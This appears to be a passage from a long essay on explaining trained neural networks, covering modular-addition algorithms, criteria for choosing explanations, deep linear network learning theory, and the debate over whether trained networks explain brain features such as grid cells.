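Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm then adds the two angles, which involves multiplying cosines and sines. The pizza algorithm averages the two points to find their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 + 1, 12 + 2, 11 + 3, 9 + 5 and 8 + 6 all make 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 1 to 7. Each total has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the total from the pair of opposite slices that contains the midpoint.

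For a possible answer c, the two algorithms give these scores, where w is the angle of one step around the circle:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the second formula depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For pairs that add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock, the right answer scores as follows.

| Pair | Hours apart | Clock score | Pizza score |
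|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two points are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another.

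Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight the two numbers equally. In the second network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the numbers. When they kept only one circle, the second network's accuracy fell to zero for numbers certain distances apart, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have concluded that it partly explained the network.

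Which algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention makes easy, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can readily compute. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention from fixed to normal, the networks switched rather sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels of attention. These aren't the only possible algorithms. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles at all, and the proportion was even lower in deeper networks.

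This result is a reason not to generalise from one network to every network that does the same task. It is not an objection to the causal standard, because the methods worked as they should and the evidence was enough to distinguish the two algorithms in these networks.

One response is to look for what the different networks share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify any whole number below 15, for example, from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one pizza network with 59 positions, a group with frequency 15 responds to about every fourth number. Other groups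 have other spacings, and the right answer is the number that is in every group's set.

The shared description leaves out how the network combines the two inputs, so it is less detailed than either of the two descriptions it covers. Whether clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail we want. Both kinds do the narrowing-down, but only one multiplies cosines, and it may stop doing so if someone changes the attention.

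### Choosing by virtues

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, or the one that explains the most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing this systematically for neural networks. They start from a case in which *A Toy Model of Universality* and a second research team gave inconsistent accounts of how the same model did an algorithmic task.

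Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect a long list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science and give most of them mathematical definitions. They consider three the most important for choosing between explanations:

- **Simplicity.** This can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it.
- **Fruitfulness.** A fruitful explanation gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they constructed it.
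- **Being hard to vary.** No small change to the explanation would improve the balance between its fit to the data and its complexity.

They also recommend unification, which is an explanation's ability to connect many observations. They measure it by how much more probable the explanation makes the observations when we consider them together than when we consider each one separately.

They define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, not just one that researchers value. They mostly refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the claim that the listed properties qualify. We can therefore use the framework to compare explanations if these properties do indicate truth, and we have to check separately whether they do so for networks.

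Of the explanatory virtues, fruitfulness has the strongest case. An explanation that correctly predicts the results of new swaps, or errors on new inputs, has passed a test it could have failed. The pizza algorithm did this when it predicted which pairs of numbers the network would handle poorly. The map was less fruitful because it broke down on unfamiliar names. But successful predictions are ordinary evidence, which matters even to someone who doesn't care about explanatory virtues.

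The case for simplicity is much stronger when we use it to limit the complexity of the allowed maps before looking at the results, because a map that could fit anything gives no support to the explanation it fits. Using simplicity to choose among explanations that have already passed the tests is harder to justify. By most people's standards, the simplest account of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied is that it adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. That account predicts every answer, and a preference for short descriptions would favour it, but looking inside the network showed that the mechanism is different.

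Simplicity would be a better guide if we knew what kind of simplicity training produces. Weight decay favours solutions with small weights, so when two candidates fit equally well, we have some reason to believe the one that needs smaller weights. This does not mean that training favours solutions that are short to describe in English. Even a sound measure of simplicity may rank two explanations equally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example in which two mirror-image explanations are equally minimal.

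The third virtue is most useful as a warning. If we can change a unit's label from AND to OR and adjust the later labels without losing accuracy, the evidence never supported the original label. We then know which part of the explanation is weak, though not which label is correct.

Looking for one explanation that covers many networks has a mixed record even within modular arithmetic. It would have led us to the right answer for multiplication, if *The Discrete-Log Clock* is right that networks multiply by the same method they use to add. But anyone who assumed in early 2023 that every network doing modular addition used the clock algorithm would have been wrong. A unified account is worth looking for, but we have to test it on further networks before we count its breadth as a reason to believe it.

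Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs the most promising approach. These use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. For a small task, running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound nearly as high with much less computation, and a false one generally won't, because the proof has to hold for the network's actual weights. Under this approach, simplicity counts only when combined with a proved claim about the network. Nobody yet knows how to prove useful bounds for large models.

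Some explanations may remain tied after every test. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every possible intervention, choosing the simpler one would be a harmless matter of convenience. The disagreement that Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with may be different. Researchers could check by looking for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

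## Explaining a network by how it was trained

Interventions and explanatory virtues help us choose among descriptions of a trained network, but only if the network has a description much shorter than its list of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that networks with human-like abilities have such a short description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by listing those weights. They conclude that, at least for now, we understand a network best through its architecture, its objective (the error that training reduces) and its learning rule. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, study how the brain learns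 and develops.

### The argument from compression

Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. To understand a system, we need a description short enough to grasp and pass on.
2. A network that matches people at a complex task has to contain a great deal of information about the world.
3. Much of this information consists of facts that do not follow from one another, so no short description can contain it.
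4. Therefore no short description of the trained weights could perform the task as well as the network does.
5. The architecture, the objective and the learning rule do have short descriptions.
6. So these are what we should try to understand.

Their example for the third step is what adults know about balloons. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. We couldn't work these facts out from a general principle. By contrast, tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

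Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which let physicists ignore the individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They don't claim to have proved that a useful description is impossible, and they suggest testing one by whether it would let us write a powerful network directly as code, without training it.

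### Short descriptions that researchers have found

Interpretability researchers have passed this test on a small scale by building a version of InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand, without training. Their plan was short, although that part of the original network has about 50,000 adjustable numbers, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how long a description has to be. Likewise, the figure of 100,000 measures how small a working network people had managed to make, not how briefly someone could describe what it does.

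*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) gives another example. Gonçalves and Welchman (2017) trained a network to judge the relative depth of objects from pairs of images, one for each eye. This requires matching the points in the two images that come from the same point on an object. Gonçalves and Welchman traced the strength and sign of the network's weights and found that it relied mainly on negative weights to suppress false matches, where one might have expected positive weights that detect true ones. The network's strategy can be stated in one sentence, and it suggests something to look for in the visual system.

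Lillicrap and Kording could accept these results, because they expect short models to work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when our head moves. Curves and the geometry of two eyes are fairly simple, and modular addition is simpler still. None of these results includes a handwritten network that can tell a cat from a dog.

A better reply is that an explanation doesn't have to replace the network. No rule could generate the numbers in a telephone directory, but we can still explain in a few words how to look one up. A language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" has to store a fact about the Colosseum, but it may retrieve that fact in the same way as thousands of others. A short account of the retrieval would explain how the model answers without containing the answers. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest dividing our description of the brain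 into compact principles and incompressible data, and we could try the same division inside a trained network. Even if they are right that no short description can do everything the network does, there could still be short explanations of particular abilities.

Lillicrap and Kording's own proposal is also incomplete, because the architecture, objective and learning rule don't determine what a network learns without the training data. Their description is short because it omits the data, which they think supplies most of the information. They agree that nobody can usefully communicate the contents of a huge set of photographs.

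Adding the training data would not be enough to explain the network either. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which we know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the entire history of training, and it still leaves open what it would mean to understand them. A training recipe explains a feature of the network only when someone works out why that kind of training produces it.

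### Learning the broad distinctions first

In 2004 Timothy Rogers and McClelland described a network that learned the properties of various animals and plants. Its hidden patterns first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Children's concepts seem to develop in a similar order. But this was a simulation with a small handmade dataset, and it was hard to tell which aspects of the data produced the order. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the same order mathematically for a simpler kind of network.

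They used a deep linear network, which has a hidden layer but no S-shaped activation function, so each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. A shallow network, with direct connections from input to output, can compute anything this network can, because we can multiply the deep network's two sets of weights together to get a single set. The deep network learns differently, however, because the correction to each set of weights depends on the current values of the other set.

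In their smallest example, the network receives the name of an item and has to predict its properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the properties that go along with it, and has a strength that measures how much of the table it accounts for. There are four modes here:

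- what all four items have in common, with strength √7, or about 2.65
- animals against plants, with strength √3, or about 1.73
- canary against salmon, with strength 1
- oak against rose, with strength 1

(In the simulation, a constant multiplied all four strengths, which doesn't affect their order.) If the initial weights are small and learning is gradual, the network learns each mode separately. The amount it has learned of a mode at time t is

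a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here s is the strength of the mode in the data, a₀ is the small amount present at the start, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The formula comes from a simpler rule for how fast a mode grows:

rate of growth = 2a(s − a)/τ

Growth is slow at first because a is close to 0, and slow at the end because a is close to s. In between it is fast, so the curve is S-shaped even though the units are linear. If a mode starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of its full strength is approximately

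t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.01, the learning times for a broad distinction and a fine one are:

animals against plants: (τ/1.73) × ln 173 = 2.98τ

canary against salmon: (τ/1) × ln 100 = 4.61τ

The network therefore learns the broad distinction in about two-thirds of the time it takes to learn the finer one. In a shallow network the formula is t = τ ln(s/ε), which gives 5.15τ for the broad distinction and 4.61τ for the finer one. These times are close, and the broad distinction no longer comes first. So the order depends on both the hidden layer and the data, although the two networks end up with the same predictions.

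To show that the result doesn't depend on this particular table, Saxe and colleagues also generated data from a branching tree, in which features occasionally change along the branches, as they do in evolution. They calculated the modes and found that broader distinctions always had greater strengths. Their work therefore explains the order in which such a network learns. From it, we can tell which properties of the network and the data matter, and what would happen if we changed them.

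### Salmon that fly and worms with bones

Saxe and colleagues account for several findings about children:

- **Broad distinctions come first.** Children generally tell animals from plants before they make finer distinctions.
- **Change comes in bursts.** Children's concepts can stay much the same for a long time and then reorganise quickly. In the network, smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each burst without slowing the burst itself.
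- **Children believe things nobody has taught them.** Some say, for example, that worms have bones.
- **Generalisation becomes narrower.** Young children who learn a new fact about one animal may extend it to distantly related ones, while older children extend it only to close relatives. The network generalises according to how similar its hidden patterns are, and early in training they are all similar.

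The false beliefs are the most surprising of these, since the network corrects its errors at every step. Its prediction that a salmon flies shows how they arise. Once the network has learned everything, the shared mode contributes 1/4, the animal mode contributes another 1/4, and the canary-salmon mode contributes −1/2, so the total is 0. If the network had learned only the first two modes, its prediction would be 1/2, the same as for the canary. Because the stages overlap, the prediction reaches only about 0.3 before it falls, given a starting value of 0.01. No example paired salmon with flying, but the network makes this mistake for a while because learning about animals in general is the fastest way to reduce its total error. In a shallow network every prediction moves steadily towards the correct value, so this kind of mistake never occurs.

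These findings were already known, and earlier simulations had reproduced some of them. Saxe and colleagues explain why they occur, but the match with children is only qualitative. They did not measure which properties children encounter, and a different environment can lead to a different order of learning. People are often quicker to learn and use names like "bird" than "animal" or "robin", whereas a network trained on data from the branching tree always learns the broadest category first. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns the middle level first if items from different middle-level categories are different enough from each other. That may well be true of the things we name, but it has to be checked, because otherwise the theory can fit either result.

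The theory also makes a new quantitative prediction, which links brain activity and behaviour. If a network has learned the task with the smallest possible weights, then

similarity of outputs = (similarity of hidden patterns)²

Both sides of the equation are tables of the similarities between every pair of items, and squaring a table means multiplying it by itself. In the example, the distinction between animals and plants is 1.73 times as strong as that between canary and salmon in the hidden patterns, and 3 times as strong in the outputs. Researchers could look for the same relation between brain recordings and people's responses. When Saxe and colleagues wrote, they knew of some evidence that categories are further apart in behaviour than in the brain, but of no detailed test of the equation.

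Another result concerns which categories a network can learn at all. Suppose K objects tend to share L features, within a world of N objects and M features. The coherence of the category is

C = signal-to-noise ratio × KL / √(NM)

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how much more common the features are inside the category than outside it. The network learns nothing about a category whose coherence is 1 or less. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a ratio of 1, a category of 40 objects sharing 40 features has a coherence of 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 objects sharing 30 features has a coherence of about 0.71, so the network can't. Psychologists could test whether people have a similar threshold by teaching them artificial categories above and below it.

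### Why upside-down faces are hard to recognise

A training history can also suggest why a mind has some feature. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, recommend training a network on a task that people perform and checking whether it develops the same feature. If it does, and similar networks trained on other tasks do not, the feature probably results from optimisation for that task.

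Face recognition is one of their cases. People are much worse at recognising faces that are upside down, more so than with most other objects. Psychologists have often taken this as a sign that the brain processes faces in a special way. Dobs, Kanwisher and two colleagues compared image-recognition networks trained on different tasks. Networks trained to identify individual faces did disproportionately badly when the faces were inverted. Networks trained to recognise kinds of objects did not show the effect, even when their training included detecting faces. A network trained to tell car models apart did worse with upside-down cars. A network trained on inverted faces was better with inverted faces than with upright ones.

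These comparisons are interventions on the training. They show that the effect in these networks depends on the task and the orientation of the training images, and that it requires no machinery designed for faces. This refutes the claim that only a system built for faces could have the effect. It also makes the effect in people less mysterious, since we mostly see faces upright and have to tell individuals apart.

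But optimisation for one task doesn't show why evolution or learning produced the effect in us. Some other task might produce it too. The network has only one training process, which has to stand in for both the evolution of our species and the experience of each person, so the result doesn't tell us how much each contributed. Evolution also doesn't optimise a brain for a single task, and a feature of the brain may be a by-product of something else or a result of limits on energy and wiring. We need evidence from people to decide. If individual experience is responsible, for instance, the effect should grow as children see more faces, and adults with long practice at telling cars apart should have unusual trouble with upside-down cars. (Similar questions arise about grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, in a later section.)

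The face study also doesn't explain how its networks recognise faces. We can know that training for a task produced the inversion effect without knowing which internal features the inverted images disrupt. Finding those features would require the methods described in earlier sections, such as intervening on the activations.

### Theories of learning and theories of mechanism

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and argue that the two can help each other. They also compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, because both are simple enough to solve exactly and their solutions suggest what to look for in more complicated systems. Like deep linear networks, more complicated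 networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones.

A theory of training could test some of the assumptions that interpretability relies on, such as the assumption that a network stores its variables as directions in the space of activations. In the network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, training fixes how the hidden patterns are arranged relative to one another, but their overall rotation is random. This gives researchers a good reason to look for directions rather than expect each variable to have its own unit. The starting weights also affect whether different networks represent items alike. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks trained from small random weights had different individual units but almost the same pattern of similarities between items. Networks trained from large random weights learned the same outputs, but even their patterns of similarities differed.

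Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the training conditions determined how much structure there was to find. A network with 200 hidden units had to imitate one with three. When the large network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights had to change a great deal, and they gathered around the directions used by the three units. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. Someone looking for traces of the three units in the lazily trained network would find mostly its initial random weights. A failure to find structure in a network may therefore reflect how it was trained more than the task.

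Looking inside networks also helps theorists explain training, because it shows them what there is to explain. Interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. Theorists have since studied simplified models to find out why training produces induction heads. Without that discovery, they would have had no reason to ask, even if they knew everything about how the language model was trained.

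Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take a long time. They know of no general theory for networks that are non-linear both in how they learn and in what they compute, and they accept that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare the role of learning mechanics to that of evolution in biology. The comparison seems apt, and it shows why the approach Lillicrap and Kording favour can't replace studying trained networks. The evolutionary history of the heart helps explain why it has valves, but we also have to examine a heart to learn how the valves work.

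The data are still too complicated to describe, but Simon and colleagues think a network often learns from a small number of their statistical properties. If so, we could explain its training without describing every example. The network that learned about canaries and oaks fits this idea, since four strengths were enough to predict the order in which it learned the distinctions. Nobody yet knows which statistics would allow similar predictions for networks trained on natural images and text.

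## What has to hold before a network explains a mind

Even if we knew what a trained network's parts represent, how it computes its answers and why training produced it, we would need three more premises to conclude anything about people. The first is that people behave as the network does, in their errors and timing as well as their successes. The second is that systems that work differently are unlikely to behave the same way. The third is that something in people corresponds to the parts of the network that produce this behavior. We can establish the third only by studying people or, for some abilities, other animals.

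### Two clocks with the same face

Researchers who compare networks with brains often stop at the match, according to Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They wrote out the reasoning that they found in published papers:

1. If a network correlates with human behaviour or brain scans, it does what people do.
2. This network correlates with them.
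3. Therefore it does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but hardly anyone believes the first premise. An image classifier can agree with people about ordinary photographs and then label a panda a gibbon after a pixel change that people can't see. If the first premise were true, this mistake would prove that the classifier had never agreed with people about the photographs. Researchers instead say that the network needs more work.

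The fact that a network and the mind behave alike does not show that they work alike. Researchers believe that if the mind worked like the network, the two would behave alike, but inferring a shared mechanism from the shared behaviour is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both show the right time, but someone who had studied only the clockwork would be wrong to infer that the other clock needs winding. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the general point that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

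One could object that scientists rarely claim to be deducing anything, and that many of the sentences Guest and Martin quote contain "may" or "suggests". A match can be evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the same match would be if people used some other method. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that people use the network's method, and a 90 per cent chance of seeing a match if they do. Seeing a match then raises our confidence to only 27 per cent if other methods would match 60 per cent of the time, but to 69 per cent if they would match 10 per cent of the time. So the inference improves when researchers look for behaviour that rival methods would not produce, such as an odd pattern of errors or the effects of a particular kind of damage.

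Guest and Martin similarly recommend that researchers state the direction of their conditionals, distinguish what a system does from how it does it, and treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Such an inference has the same form as affirming the consequent, but it is reasonable when there are good rival explanations to compare. They suspect that research using neural networks to study brains doesn't yet have enough good rival explanations.

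Background knowledge can also support the step from model to target. Guest and Martin take an example from the philosopher John Norton. We can measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element and apply the result to every other sample, because we know that the samples are alike in the relevant way. We can't do this with wax, since different waxes are different mixtures. Nobody yet knows enough about the brain's mechanisms to say whether networks and brains are alike in the way this kind of inference requires.

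### Matching the parts

David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011 that a model explains a system only if its parts map onto the system's parts, a requirement known as model-to-mechanism mapping (3M). As Suzuki and Sugawara describe it, at least some of the model's variables must correspond to components or activities in the system, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations in the system. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, for example, accurately describe how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes, but they don't specify how the membrane lets ions through, so by this standard they don't fully explain the changes.

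Trained networks fit 3M badly if we read it as asking for a neuron to go with every unit. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2024) therefore proposed a version called 3M++, which allows the model to be more abstract than the brain. It has two conditions:

- **A runnable model that predicts behaviour.** The model has to take the same kind of input as the target, perform a relevant task and predict the target's patterns of behaviour.
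- **Transform similarity.** Researchers have to be able to match the model's activity to the brain's with the same kind of mathematical transformation that they need to match one individual's brain to another's.

The second condition is less obvious. Neurons in two monkeys don't pair off one to one, so researchers compare the monkeys by predicting each neuron's activity in one from a weighted sum of the activity of neurons in the other. If such sums account for 60 per cent of the variation, it would be unfair to expect more of a network. A network that accounts for 57 per cent does 95 per cent as well as another monkey.

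Cao and Yamins think that one kind of image-recognition network, which Yamins helped to develop, meets both conditions. It takes natural images, makes errors much like those of people and other primates, and has layers that match successive stages of the brain's visual pathway. The lower layers best predict an early area called V1, the middle layers V4, and the higher layers the inferotemporal cortex, where the pathway ends. This ordered match is more convincing than a single correlation, because a network could predict the last area well and still get the earlier stages wrong.

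Still, researchers test transform similarity by measuring how well one set of activity predicts another, so a match can arise for uninteresting reasons. Suzuki and Sugawara, who think current language models don't satisfy 3M++, report that even untrained language models predicted some of the brain's response to sentences. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same brain scans and attributed much of the success of such models to simple variables like sentence length and word position.

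### Is opacity the problem?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a model's opacity limits our understanding less than missing evidence for the link between the model and its target. Schelling's model supports her view because it is fully transparent, and the missing evidence is about cities. The study of upside-down faces also supports it, since experiments on people could test the study's explanation even if the networks stayed opaque.

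This seems right for conclusions about why a mind has some feature, but it is harder to accept for conclusions about mechanism. To apply 3M, we have to know what the model's parts do before we can look for their counterparts in the brain, so if the network is opaque, we have no link to test. Missing evidence about the target may be the bigger obstacle in most cases, but sometimes we have to learn how the network works before we can get that evidence.

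### Cells that fire in a lattice

Research on grid cells is a good test of these requirements, because neuroscientists know in unusual detail what the cells do. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when an animal is in one or a few places. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings.

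Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the evidence that grid cells serve path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. The leading account of the mechanism is a hand-designed model, the continuous attractor network. It works like this:

1. Each grid cell excites several partner cells that have the same lattice but fire strongly only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.
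2. Each partner excites grid cells whose lattice is shifted in its preferred direction.
3. When the animal walks north, the north-preferring partners are the most active, so the activity moves to the grid cells for positions further north.

Neuroscientists have found the partner cells, and the connections they estimated from the timing of the cells' firing follow the shifted pattern. In mice, deleting a receptor from this part of the brain disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to location, and the mice became worse at path integration. This is the kind of evidence 3M requires, because the model has identifiable parts with counterparts in the brain, and interfering with the brain has the expected effect.

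Researchers used trained networks to study a different question, why the brain uses such an unusual code. If a network trained only to path-integrate developed grid cells, that would suggest that brains have them because of path integration. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a network trained to navigate, and Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei reported units with grids, often square ones, in a simpler network. Critics later argued that the hexagons in Banino's network were no more regular than those in smoothed random noise. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, offered a mathematical theory of when such patterns form, and their networks produced much clearer hexagons.

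### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal's position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, activation function, training method and format in which the network had to output the position. They counted a network as successful at path integration if its average error was below 10 centimetres. Their criterion for grid cells was lenient, requiring only one unit with a high enough score on a standard measure of hexagonal regularity.

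Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few of those developed grid cells. Whether they did depended mostly on what the network was trained to output. Networks trained to output coordinates didn't develop grid cells, and neither did networks whose output units had to act like place cells with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response. Grid cells appeared when the target response was a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which modellers make by subtracting a broad bump from a narrow one, but only for particular shapes of that response.

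The reason is mathematical. Any such shape is a sum of waves, and training tends to fill the hidden units with whichever wave is strongest in the target. In one dimension, the strength of the wave with frequency k is

strength = (height × width of narrow bump) × e^(−(narrow width)²k²/2) − (height × width of broad bump) × e^(−(broad width)²k²/2)

If the narrow bump has a height and width of 1 and the broad bump is twice as wide, the strengths are as follows.

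| Frequency k | Narrow bump alone | Minus a broad bump of equal height | Minus a broad bump of equal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The sign makes no difference, because the theory depends on the square of each strength. In the first two columns of strengths, the uniform component is the largest, so there is no reason for a lattice to form. In the last column, the uniform component cancels and the strongest wave has a frequency close to 1, or about one peak for every 6.5 widths of the narrow bump. The target itself therefore favors a particular spacing, and the spacing of the grids in the trained networks did increase with the width of the target bump. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but the papers' code scaled the bumps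 in a way that resembles the last column. When they trained networks on the targets as described, they got no grids.

Three of their other results bear on whether the networks resemble the brain:

- They ran 1,086 networks with targets that the theory said should work, close to the best known setting. Only one produced grids as good as those from the best setting, and two copies that differed only in their random starting point did not.
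- When they made the simulated place cells more realistic, with several firing places each and a mixture of sizes, the networks tracked position just as accurately but had no grid cells.
- Almost every network that did have grids had a single module, whereas the brain has several.

These results show that training on path integration is not enough to produce grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that different objectives can lead to the same representation, so finding the brain's representation in a network doesn't reveal the brain's objective. One objective can also have several solutions, so even the right objective may not lead a network to the brain's solution. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the first problem by reporting hexagonal grids in a network that navigated by vision and, having no memory, could not have been adding up its movements.

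### The reply, and where the dispute stands

In a reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues contested the analysis and the simulations, and argued that readers should judge both against the theory already published. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by the same group, lists non-negative firing rates and targets with an inhibitory surround among the conditions for grids. It also reports that the trained networks fit brain recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

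If the theory is right, most of the 11,000 networks failed because they didn't meet its conditions, so counting them does little to test the theory. This is a fair answer to the headline number, but it doesn't address the 1,086 networks that were supposed to work or the more realistic place cells. The critics published two more papers in 2023. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, repeats that grids almost never appear unless researchers insert them by other means. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* concludes that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

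Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for fine-tuning is fatal, since the brain might have the right settings. They see the inhibitory surround as a more serious problem, because the theory depends on it and a plain bump fits real place cells better. They also think path integration is an essential part of the explanation. Without it, the objectives that produce hexagons give lattices at different angles, some rotated 30 degrees from others. Adding path integration lines them up, as in a real module. When the lattices are identical except for a shift, knowing which cell in a module is active and that the animal took a step north is enough to determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is, which wouldn't be possible if the cells fired in scattered places.

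One paper summarises what the best code for position would be when neurons are scarce. It uses "linear" for an objective that keeps rewarding a code for separating two positions that are already easy to tell apart. A non-linear objective stops rewarding this, so the code improves where positions are still easy to confuse.

| | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
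| Linear objective | Place cells with one firing place | One module of grid cells |
| Non-linear objective | Place cells with several scattered firing places | Several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Only two models, one from Dorrell's group and one from Schaeffer's, have produced several aligned modules as the best solution, and both use an objective that Dorrell's group proposed. So the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Path integration is not enough to produce grid cells by itself, but it can produce them when combined with an accurate code and limits like those on real neurons. It is still unclear which limits are necessary, and no model of this kind reproduces both the modules and the direction-sensitive partner cells.

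### Similar grids, different mechanisms

The partner cells matter because the brain seems to use them to do the updating. Two groups that Dorrell and Whittington cite studied how standard trained networks do this updating and found that they use a different population of units, which fire in parallel bands across the floor. The networks could still path-integrate without their grid cells. A third group, Chu and colleagues (2025), explained why. The network splits movement in the plane into movements along two separate directions, and the band-like units track each one. The network builds the hexagonal units from the bands because the target rewards the hexagonal pattern.

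The grid cells in such a network are therefore like the second clock. They resemble the grid cells in mice but don't do the job those cells appear to do, so the network fails 3M for the mechanism of path integration. It comes much closer to passing the second condition of 3M++. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a report that networks of this sort predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice nearly as well as activity from other mice did. They suspect that the best networks scored highly because their activity was more varied, which makes the mouse data easier to fit with a weighted sum. Across several architectures, they found that more varied activity correlated with higher scores, though they call this evidence preliminary. If they are right, a network can pass transform similarity with the wrong mechanism. The behavioural condition would not necessarily reveal the error, since tracking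 position to within 10 centimetres doesn't show whether a network makes the same mistakes as an animal.

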